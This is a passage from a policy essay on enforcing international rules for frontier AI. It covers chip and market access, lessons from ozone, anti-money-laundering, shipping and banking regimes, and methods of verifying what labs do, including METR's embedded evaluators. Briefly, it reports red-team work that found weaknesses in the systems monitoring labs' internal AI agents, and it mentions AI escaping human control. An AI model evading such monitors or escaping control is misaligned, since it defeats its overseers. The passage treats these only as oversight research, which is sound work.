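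According to Parekh, the US government and American labs moved in November to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at once. Blocking all three makes more sense than blocking one, since each can partly replace the others. It is too early to know how well this has worked.

### Customers, research and money

Customers are the main thing governments outside the United States can withhold from American labs. The European Union can already order a model off its market. Losing European revenue would hurt a lab that had borrowed heavily to build data centres, though the legal process could take longer than the lab needs to train its next model. The threat matters less to a developer that gives its model away, because its users pay it little or nothing and can keep their copies.

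Shared safety research is a poor thing to withhold. A lab that loses access to it will work just as fast but less safely, so the penalty also puts everyone else at risk. The organisation would do better to share urgent safety findings with all labs and withhold something else.

Withholding shared profits would be a cleaner penalty. If the leading labs paid part of their income into a common fund, the fund could stop paying any member that broke the rules. It could not recover money it had already paid out, so it would have to spread payments over many years. A lab that expected to win the race outright might also decide it no longer needed the money.

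### Two offers of access

O'Keefe's Chips for Peace turns these goods into a package of three commitments:

- Members regulate their own frontier labs to a common safety standard.
- The countries that gain most from AI share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
- Members coordinate export controls and security so that outsiders cannot build or steal dangerous models and undercut the other two commitments.

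A central body would write standards for each country to put into its own law, as under jurisdictional certification. The body's experts would inspect members, and members would also assess one another. A country that did not comply could be expelled, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

The second commitment is meant to make the offer attractive. Poorer members might receive subsidised access to models, computing power to run them, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to lead in deciding what they would find useful. He also warns that a country might take shared chips or model weights and then leave. Access that the supplying countries can cut off, such as an account on a data centre abroad, avoids this risk but leaves the member dependent on them.

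The plan works best if private companies build most frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. O'Keefe expects problems if governments build frontier systems themselves or regulate their national champions leniently for security reasons.

Altman did not specify whether the technology his forum would offer its members included chips as well as models. If it included only models, the offer would be fairly weak, because countries outside the forum could use open-weight models instead. Refusing service to those countries would also conflict with the goal Altman and Pachocki set for OpenAI in June of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

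The United States briefly had a scheme with some of these features on paper. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, was meant to give access to the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips to those willing to accept safety and security conditions. The rule sorted every country into one of three groups, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Before most of the rule took effect, the Trump administration signalled that it would repeal it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later adopted a policy of not enforcing some of the rule's licence requirements. Any organisation that relied on American chips would risk a similar reversal at every change of president.

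### A lab has less to lose than a country

A country with no frontier lab needs nearly everything on the list. The leading labs already have models and chips, so the organisation would have to threaten to cut off their future chip supply, their rented computers or their access to customers.

A lab cut off from new chips would fall behind gradually, but the gap could become large. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1, the largest in September 2024, had the computing power of 100,000 H100s. A lab that had owned all of it and received no chips since would now have about an eleventh of the capacity of Colossus 2. But this penalty depends on rivals continuing to add computing power, and it would do little to deter a lab that thought its next model would decide the race.

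Labs that rent their computers could lose them much sooner. Anthropic, for instance, uses Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. Google runs its own data centres and designs its own chips, although it relies on outside manufacturers to make them.

A bigger problem is finding someone to carry out the threat. The United States controls most of the chips, cloud services and models that its labs need, so only the American government could quickly cut off an American lab. Other members could close their markets to the lab. The Netherlands could in theory stop exporting ASML's machines, but that would first hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and elsewhere, and all their customers. Conditional access therefore gives the organisation real power over most countries, but over American labs only if the US government agrees to enforce it.

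### Does withholding chips push rivals to build their own?

China was trying to build an independent chip industry before the latest controls, and the controls give it more reason to. They also help Huawei find and fix faults in its technology. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI explains that as controls push more work onto Huawei's chips, Chinese labs will find such faults and help Huawei fix them. Nvidia improved its own software in much the same way.

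So far China's own chips have not come close to replacing American ones, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. An organisation that started soon would have several years in which exclusion would hurt, and less power after that. China might have sought independence whatever the United States did, since any government would worry about relying on a rival for something so important.

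Threatening to stop chip sales probably creates less pressure to build alternatives than a ban already in force. While Chinese labs can still buy American chips, they have good reason to use the better product, and they have something to lose. Once the United States has banned a chip, it can no longer use that chip as a threat unless it is willing to sell it again.

The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep export controls on chips, calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Access to those chips would be a large reward for accepting safety rules. Many American politicians would refuse to offer it because China would be a much stronger competitor if it took the chips and later broke the rules.

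### Is it an attempt to keep others behind?

American chip controls do not make access conditional on safety, so China can't get them lifted by making its AI safer. The November rule is meant to stop companies based in "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models, however careful those companies are. A January rule did set conditions for selling some chips to China, according to the Federal Register (2026). Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States, buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory had to test every shipment. These conditions protect American supply and security, but they do not require Chinese labs to test their models.

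A government that already suspects the United States of trying to hold it back would have little reason to see an American-led organisation differently, especially if it used the same controls. Amodei's proposal to the G7 for a trade framework that excludes China would strengthen that suspicion. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join Chips for Peace, but points out that the dangers of AI will probably affect democracies and non-democracies alike. If China could never qualify, withholding chips could only slow it down, not persuade it to join.

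In Nordhaus's model, even the regions that stay out generally prefer a club with modest carbon prices and tariffs to no club, because they benefit from everyone else's emissions cuts. Outsiders to an AI club would also benefit from a lower risk of disaster, but they would lose access to a technology with thousands of ordinary uses, in medicine and education for example. That loss could easily outweigh a reduction in a risk they may not take seriously.

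The organisation could make exclusion fairer by publishing what a country must do to join, restoring access once it complies, and letting it appeal to someone other than its main competitor. It could also restrict only the large clusters that labs need for frontier training, and leave ordinary services open to everyone. The United States would show good faith most convincingly by accepting that its own labs could lose chips under the same rules.

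## Has the threat of losing market access made international rules work elsewhere?

Governments have used access to their markets to enforce international rules on chemicals, banks and ships. The results range from almost complete success to laws that hardly anyone enforces. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) explains that treaties often restrict trade with countries that haven't joined, unless those countries meet the treaty's requirements anyway. At the start of all four cases below, those who followed strict rules risked losing business to those who didn't, as a careful AI lab does.

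### Ozone: a ban on trade with outsiders

In the 1980s, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and solvents. These gases destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. A country that banned CFCs on its own would pay for protecting everyone, and its factories might move to a country without a ban. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 therefore set a common timetable for cutting production and use. Governments tightened it several times, eventually requiring rich countries to stop making CFCs by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010.

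The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in January 1990, and later amendments extended the ban to other chemicals. Members also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members and refuse products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. UNEP's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties* includes decisions on whether to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them. In 1993 members decided that such a ban wasn't feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but can't easily tell whether a factory used them to clean a circuit board.

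A non-member that proved it kept to the limits faced no trade restrictions, as Brack notes in a study of these measures. An AI treaty would need a similar exception, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but cannot join UN treaties.

Every member of the UN has now joined the Montreal Protocol. A 2022 scientific assessment for the UN found that countries had eliminated nearly 99% of the banned substances, and projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

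It is hard to say how much of this the trade restrictions achieved, because every country joined and none remains outside for comparison. Brack reports that the negotiators later disagreed about their purpose. Some had mainly wanted to attract as many members as possible, while others had wanted to stop factories from moving abroad and saw wide membership as a side effect.

South Korea considered expanding its own CFC production but joined the treaty in 1992, apparently because it feared losing Western customers. China and India stayed out in 1987 despite the trade restrictions, and it took money to persuade them. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after rich members agreed to a fund that would cover poorer countries' extra costs. The fund has since received more than $4 billion. But the treaty did not make clear whether a rich country that failed to pay was breaking the rules, or what poorer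 countries could do about it, a weakness Duval examined in a law journal. Countries that accept limits on AI in return for shared benefits would also worry about what they could do if those benefits were withheld.

The ban was also unusually easy to obey. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A worldwide ban would let it sell a newer, more expensive product without competition from cheap CFCs. Panels of experts, many of them engineers from industry, told governments which uses could switch to substitutes and how soon. The treaty allowed exceptions where no substitute existed. The encyclopaedia article *Montreal Protocol* mentions exceptions for asthma inhalers and for fire-suppression systems in submarines and aircraft.

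Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. *Strengthening the global regulation of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol* (Du Toit, 2023) describes how members added HFCs to the treaty in 2016. The members could do this because they already had a forum, a fund and expert panels that they trusted.

Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018, American government scientists found that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

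### Money laundering: a public list

The United States made money laundering a crime in 1986. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse said American officials soon saw that acting alone would put their banks at a disadvantage and that criminals could use banks elsewhere. In 1989 the G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which wrote 40 recommendations for national law, such as requiring banks to find out who their customers are and look more closely at risky ones.

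The FATF has only about 40 members and its recommendations are not legally binding, but regional bodies have extended them to more than 200 countries and territories. Evaluators grade each country, and a country with too many failing grades gets time to improve before the FATF puts it on a public list. Most listed countries are on the "grey list", which means they have promised to fix their problems. In October 2026 the FATF took Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco off that list and warned Vietnam about its slow progress (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). A shorter blacklist covers Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) notes that the FATF asks for countermeasures against only Iran and North Korea.

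Grey-listing carries no official penalty. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022), a review of Morse's book, explains that banks penalise listed countries themselves. Regulators fine banks that handle criminal money, so a bank has good reason to check payments from a listed country more slowly, charge more for them or stop serving the country. Banks in the listed country then press their own government to change the law. The FATF therefore doesn't have to persuade its members to vote for a penalty.

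Countries listed by the FATF do tend to change their laws. In her talk, Morse reported that nearly 100% of listed countries had adopted a strong law against terrorist financing within five years, compared with about 25% of unlisted ones. None of the listed countries had such a law in 2009, while about 20% of never-listed countries did. Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, moved more slowly than many listed countries. The two groups differ in other ways, and the FATF tells listed countries exactly which laws to pass, so the gap may overstate the effect of the threat of lost business. But an increase this large would be hard to explain without the list.

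Researchers disagree about how much a listed country actually loses:

- Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that international banks moved money out of listed countries. The estimate was a fall of around 15%, but it rested on only ten listed countries. In data covering all 47 countries listed in that period, the fall is close to zero.
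- Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP.
- Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to separate the listing itself from what banks already knew about a country. They found that inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, and that only 40–70% of the loss came back after a country left the list.

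The threat can work even if the smallest estimate is right, as long as finance ministers believe a larger one. But if several countries ignored the list and lost nothing, others might stop worrying about it.

The laws have had much less impressive results. In its own review, FATF (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed were only low to moderately effective at getting banks and other businesses to prevent laundering, and just 10% supervised those businesses effectively. FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach. Nershi (2024) notes that 96% of states largely meet the requirement to make laundering a crime, but that leaks and field experiments show banks failing to check their customers, with wealthy countries among the worst.

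Nobody knows whether the rules have reduced money laundering. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds, but add that these figures leave out the criminals whom the rules discourage. Morse finds that terrorist attacks are fewer and less deadly after countries adopt strong laws, but she doesn't claim that the laws caused the drop, since a country worried about terrorism may take other measures at the same time.

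The list has also hurt people who had nothing to do with crime. In Morse's account, some banks found it cheaper to leave small countries than to check each customer, and for a while no international bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Cloud companies that faced fines for renting chips to a prohibited lab might also stop serving whole countries.

### Shipping: inspections in port

A ship follows the law of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can usually choose the flag. Countries earn fees by registering foreign ships, which gives them a reason to attract owners, and a strict country can lose its fleet to one with lower taxes and looser inspections. Critics call the looser registries flags of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. The International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, sets common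 safety standards but leaves each flag country to enforce them on the shipowners who pay it fees.

Ports provide a second check through port state control, which Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* describes as checking whether visiting foreign ships follow the international rules on safety, pollution and crews' conditions. In 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany, and four years later European governments agreed to coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). Coordination matters because a strict port can lose trade to a lax one nearby. Other regions have since made similar agreements.

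Port inspectors apply the main shipping conventions to every ship, including ships from countries that never accepted them. A registry therefore gains little by staying out of a treaty if its customers want to visit major ports.

An inspector who finds a serious fault can detain the ship until the owner repairs it, and ports can ban a ship that keeps failing. The Paris MoU (2026) also ranks flags as white, grey or black, based on three years of inspections and detentions. Ships under a low-ranked flag are inspected more often, so careless owners cause delays for the registry's other customers, which gives the registry a commercial reason to turn bad ships away. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been on the white list for years, which shows that a country can compete for foreign ships without being lax.

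Recent figures are discouraging. Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, leading to 688 detentions (4.18%) and 19 bans, according to Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non-compliance*. The detention rate was 3.15% in 2018, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published* (2019). In the Black Sea region, the rate reached 6.78% in 2025, the highest since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. The Tokyo MOU, which covers Asia and the Pacific, says that the number of under-performing ships has risen for three years. Its detentions rose from 526 in 2021 to 1,255 in 2025, according to LMITAC (2026), though the pandemic disrupted inspections in 2021.

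A higher detention rate can mean that ships are getting worse, or that inspectors are stricter or better at choosing which ships to visit, so accidents are a better measure of safety. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* repeats the organisation's claim that its work has made shipping safer, based on accidents having fallen along with the detention rate. But ship design and navigation have also improved, and the organisation is judging its own work.

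Studies that follow individual ships are more convincing. Pierre Cariou and colleagues found in 2008, using Swedish inspection records, that a ship had 63% fewer faults at its next inspection. Sabine Knapp and Philip Hans Franses estimated in 2007 that an inspection could lower a ship's chance of a very serious accident by about 5%. Port inspections therefore seem to help modestly.

One reason may be that the penalty is small. Suppose a ship earns $20,000 a day and a detention lasts five days. At a 4% risk of detention, an inspection costs the owner $4,000 on average, much less than a major repair. Neglected ships face a higher risk, but some can avoid strict ports. Many of the old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil do this, and some sail under false flags.

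### Banking: a rule that banks learned to get around

A bank's capital is the money its owners can lose before depositors and other lenders do. More capital makes a bank safer, but bankers complain that it lowers profits. After several Latin American countries could not repay their loans in the early 1980s, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that they would lose business to Japanese competitors, which held less.

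The United States and Britain agreed on a joint banking standard in January 1987. Foreign banks had to worry that it would also apply to their branches in New York and London. Japan and the other members of the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, accepted a common rule the following year. The threat of losing access to two financial centres helped create the agreement, but the committee itself cannot punish anyone.

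The 1988 rule, now known as Basel I, required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by their supposed risk. Loans to companies counted in full, most home loans counted at half their value, and bonds from rich governments were not counted. A bank with $8 million of capital could therefore lend $100 million to companies, $200 million to home buyers, or any amount to rich governments.

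At first the rule seemed to work. Among large banks in the main industrial countries, the average ratio of capital to weighted assets rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Investors also wanted stronger banks after the debt crisis, so the rule was not the only cause of the rise.

Banks then found ways to take more risk with the same capital. They packaged home loans into securities. Regulators gave the securities with the best credit ratings a weight of only 20%, so the same $8 million could now support $500 million of them. Basel I also required no capital for promises to lend that lasted up to a year. Banks set up separate companies to hold risky assets and promised to lend to them for 364 days at a time. When investors fled those companies in 2007, the banks had to take the risk back.

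Basel II, published in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate risk. In June 2007 British regulators allowed the mortgage lender Northern Rock to do so. This lowered the amount of capital the bank needed, and in July it announced a bigger dividend. By September, customers were queuing to withdraw their savings. The immediate problem was that Northern Rock could no longer borrow, but its reported capital had shown little sign of trouble.

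The committee later tested how much the results of such models could differ by having 32 banks assess the same imaginary loans. It reported in 2013 that the choice of model alone could move a bank's ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%.

Basel III, the response to the financial crisis, demanded more capital and added a simpler limit that ignores risk weights. A later package restricted how much a bank can gain from its own models. Countries have adopted this package unevenly, partly because each is watching the others:

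- The European Union applied most of it from January 2025, but twice postponed the part on trading risks because of worries about competition with American banks.
- Britain moved its start date to January 2027 to see what the United States would do.
- American regulators proposed raising the largest banks' requirements by about 16% in 2023. After heavy lobbying, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision offered about 9% in 2024, and the country entered 2026 without a final rule.

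In 2014 the Basel Committee graded the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade. No member closed its market to European banks, and it is hard to imagine one doing so.

### Why some rules changed behaviour and others changed paperwork

| | Are there few firms to watch? | Can outsiders see violations? | Is it cheap to comply? | Do members gain by applying the penalty? | Result |
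|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone** | Yes | Mostly, in goods and in the air | Yes, once substitutes existed | Yes, makers of substitutes did | Production almost ended |
| **Money laundering** | No | Laws yes, enforcement rarely | Cheap to pass a law, expensive to enforce it | Banks avoid fines | Many laws, weak enforcement |
| **Shipping** | No, but major ports are few | Mostly, during an inspection | Usually | Safer coasts, at a small cost in trade | Fewer faults, but many bad ships remain |
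| **Banking** | Fairly few large banks | Poorly, because risk is hard to measure | No | Rarely | More capital, then years of evasion |

How easily outsiders can check what a rule is meant to change seems to explain much of the difference between real compliance and compliance on paper. Four cases can't prove which condition matters most, though, particularly since the ozone treaty met all of them. Anyone can read a new law against money laundering, so governments passed laws. Supervisors could read a bank's capital ratio but could not easily check the risk behind it, so banks improved the ratio. Port inspectors examine the ship itself, and ships' faults do decrease.

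How hard a rule is to follow also matters. For years, countries could satisfy the FATF by passing a law, which was relatively easy. Proper supervision is harder because it requires trained staff and upsets powerful companies. Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance* reports that nearly 70% of the countries the FATF had assessed still had major or structural weaknesses in prosecuting terrorist financing, although almost every country now has a law against it.

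All the penalties also work better against small countries than large ones. The grey list has included several American allies but never the United States, even though Morse points out that American laws on trusts and property have helped people hide money there. Aviation penalties have the same weakness. Port inspections are a partial exception, because an inspector can detain a ship from any country without asking a committee to condemn its government.

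### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

There are only a few frontier labs, and they depend on a few chip suppliers, so an international AI organisation would have far fewer companies to watch than the FATF does. That advantage may not last for rules about a fixed level of danger, because smaller developers can reach that level as training gets cheaper.

How easily outsiders can check compliance depends on the rule. They can see a large data centre from space and test a released model themselves, but they can't see whether a lab shortened its safety tests or used an unreleased model to build the next one. On these questions AI is most like banking, where the company understands the product better than its regulator and measures much of the risk itself. The organisation could borrow the Basel Committee's test by giving several evaluators the same model and comparing their findings.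 If the findings differed widely, a passing grade would mean little. The organisation could also combine complicated risk scores with simple limits that are harder to manipulate, such as a fixed waiting period.

Labs can comply cheaply with rules that require some safeguards, but not with rules that require them to slow down. A lab can add better misuse filters or stronger security and still sell its model, much as a refrigerator maker could switch coolants. A lab that waits while a rival releases a newer model falls behind, and no technical substitute prevents that, so the organisation would have to make the rival wait too.

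Substitutes can also weaken the penalty. Countries outside the ozone treaty still needed to sell in members' markets, whereas outsiders can already use open-weight models instead of the best AI.

Whether members would gain from applying the penalty depends on what they withhold. Chip sellers lose money when exports stop, but a country with its own AI companies can benefit from refusing a foreign lab's model, because those companies gain customers. Governments might therefore call a model unsafe to protect a local company, though published tests and a right of appeal would make that harder. A country with no good alternative to the model would lose a useful tool by refusing it, and might hesitate to do so even when the danger was real.

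For governments without a frontier lab, port inspection is probably the most useful of the four models. They could agree on one set of tests and apply it to every model sold in their markets. They would not need American or Chinese permission, and a lab could not escape the tests by moving to a country with weaker rules. They would have to act together, as ports do, because a lab could more easily abandon one small market than a whole group. But a ship must enter the port to unload, while users can often reach a blocked AI service through another country. Inspection would also come after the lab had trained the model and perhaps used it for months, so it would do more to make products safer than to slow the race.

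A body that graded countries on their AI laws, as the FATF first did with money laundering, could probably get countries to pass many new laws within a few years. The number of laws would be a poor measure of success if labs kept cutting their tests short. The FATF published its recommendations in 1990 but didn't grade countries on how well their systems worked until the round of evaluations that began in 2013. An AI organisation could avoid that delay by collecting evidence on the labs from the beginning, such as how long they tested each model, what evaluators found, and whether anyone held back a release as a result.

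## How would inspectors check a frontier lab?

To collect that evidence, the organisation would need answers to four questions about each lab:

- How much compute is it using, and for what?
- Did it run the tests that the rules require?
- Do its safeguards against misuse and theft work?
- Has it slowed down as much as it promised?

Compute is easier to check than tests or safeguards because it is physical. A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Outsiders can check a lab's tests by reading the records or repeating the tests. They can also attack a safeguard to see whether it holds, though a safeguard that survives the first attack may fail the next.

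A slowdown is the hardest to check, because research leaves little physical trace. A researcher might discover in a small experiment how to train models with half the compute, and the discovery might fit in a few lines of code. AI progress depends on algorithms and data as well as compute (Scher, 2026), so a lab could keep advancing without adding chips. Scher's paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. Some are not ready to use, and others may be undesirable.

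Even inspectors with good access may struggle to measure how fast a lab is improving its models. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks trying to measure this at Anthropic. Its main analysis of benchmark scores found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If an agreement had limited every lab to 1.5 times its earlier rate, METR would have had trouble proving that Anthropic had broken it.

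Rules about dates, such as Amodei's 14-day wait, are easier to check, because a lab's computer systems can record when it finished a model and what its staff used it for afterwards. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says that one of the most useful facts METR saw was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Some of those models never reached the public. An agreement to slow down could therefore set dates for events such as the start of a training run, first internal use and release. Labs could still make smaller discoveries between those dates, so it would only partly control the pace.

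### What each method can show

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A country can study satellite images or customs records on its own, but it needs permission to inspect a data centre abroad. Chip-based checks work only if there are rules about the hardware.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Ready now? |
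|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from chipmakers and cloud companies | Who owns or rents a lot of compute | What they use it for | Yes, if the law requires them |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres, including undeclared ones | Small sites, and what happens inside | Yes |
| Data centre visits | Missing, extra or altered chips | What the chips are computing | Yes, with the owner's consent |
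| Records of training runs | The size of a run, and the data and methods used | Runs that the lab did not record | Yes, but without proof that they are complete |
| Chip-based checks | Large training runs, even if the lab doesn't report them | Small experiments, and chips without the feature | No |
| Model tests | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out | Yes, but imperfect |
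| Interviews and whistleblowers | Skipped tests and secret projects | Whatever staff don't know or won't tell | Yes, but legal protection varies |

Company reports are most useful when inspectors can compare them. If a chipmaker reports selling 50,000 chips to a lab that declares only 40,000, inspectors can ask about the other 10,000. Documents from suppliers of the many other specialised components in AI data centres could also reveal undeclared sites, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes combining checks on cloud customers, physical audits, data sent by the chips themselves and tracking of critical components.

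During a visit, inspectors could compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. They could also watch everything that goes in or out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates such continuous monitoring as highly feasible within two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras that the parties could monitor jointly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to something similar at missile factories under the START treaty. Inspectors would probably want to install their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips.

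*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors examine randomly chosen chips or racks, rather than all of them, and only in the largest data centres, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. If 1% of the chips in a data centre have been altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the data centre has 10,000 chips or 100,000.

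But an inspector who has counted every chip still doesn't know what they are computing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to find out in three steps:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights of the model it is training.
2. The lab keeps records of the data and code behind every training run. Inspectors pick some snapshots and check that the recorded training would really have produced them.
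3. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can build up a large stock of chips outside the system.

Snapshots taken by a lab's chips would show whether it had trained a model above a compute threshold, even if it had not reported the run. Chipmakers would first have to build the snapshot feature and secure it against tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that one failure would not ruin the whole system. Some layers are built into chips, some use separate devices attached to the chips, and some rely on people. Many of the devices do not exist yet.

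Model tests are already routine. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially more capable than an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers. METR had access to the model through a programming interface, and Anthropic supplied some further information. METR drafted the public summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Such tests help answer the question about safeguards, but inspectors can learn little from them about how the lab behaves when no one is testing.

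Staff can fill some of that gap. Suppose 50 people know about a secret training run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The real chance may be much lower, because colleagues share loyalties and fears. Laws can make a report more likely by banning retaliation, overriding confidentiality agreements and giving staff someone outside the company to contact. They can also offer rewards, as in the US, where the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in large cases. These measures don't help much if the employee's own government runs the secret project.

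The organisation could therefore start with company reports, satellite images, agreed visits, model tests and interviews. If labs and their governments cooperated, these would answer much of the first three questions. Rival governments that expect each other to cheat would also want the chip-based checks, which need more research.

### Evaluators who work inside a lab

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making promises about pace verifiable. On 15 October 2026, a month after he committed Anthropic to the idea, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

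Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can make them redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face and several other organisations about similar work.

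Donors fund METR. It does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier labs, though it uses significant free access to the companies' models. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office. In August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.

METR published its most detailed study of a lab, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Work on the study began on 12 August, nine weeks before Anthropic announced the new access, so it mostly reflects the earlier arrangement. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa reports that METR saw more than it had expected to, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.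 METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of that document, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Someone who read only the public version would not have known how close the company was to a doubling.

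METR's shorter assignments have also turned up problems:

- In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report drew too much from a small staff survey.
- In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.
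- One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and METR reported several new weaknesses in March. In October it reported more at OpenAI, after a similar exercise with the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

Google and Meta have also given METR access. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they took part in a one-month pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents that labs use internally.

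The November study also showed how much control a lab still has over what outside reviewers can publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other labs go faster. That concern is reasonable for anyone who wants to slow the race, but it also helps a company justify keeping its commercial secrets.

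Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. An inspector would need this information to tell whether a lab was using a slowdown to make its models safer.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to lab employees and no power that Anthropic cannot take away. METR itself has disclosed such ties, and says it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges wrote this a month before METR's team moved in, and METR has since published findings that were probably unwelcome to Anthropic. But the point about power still stands, because METR itself notes that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

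Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Labs do not make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If she is right, embedded evaluators can for now confirm that a lab ran its tests and waited as long as it promised, but they can give only an informed opinion on whether its models are safe.

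### How bank supervisors differ

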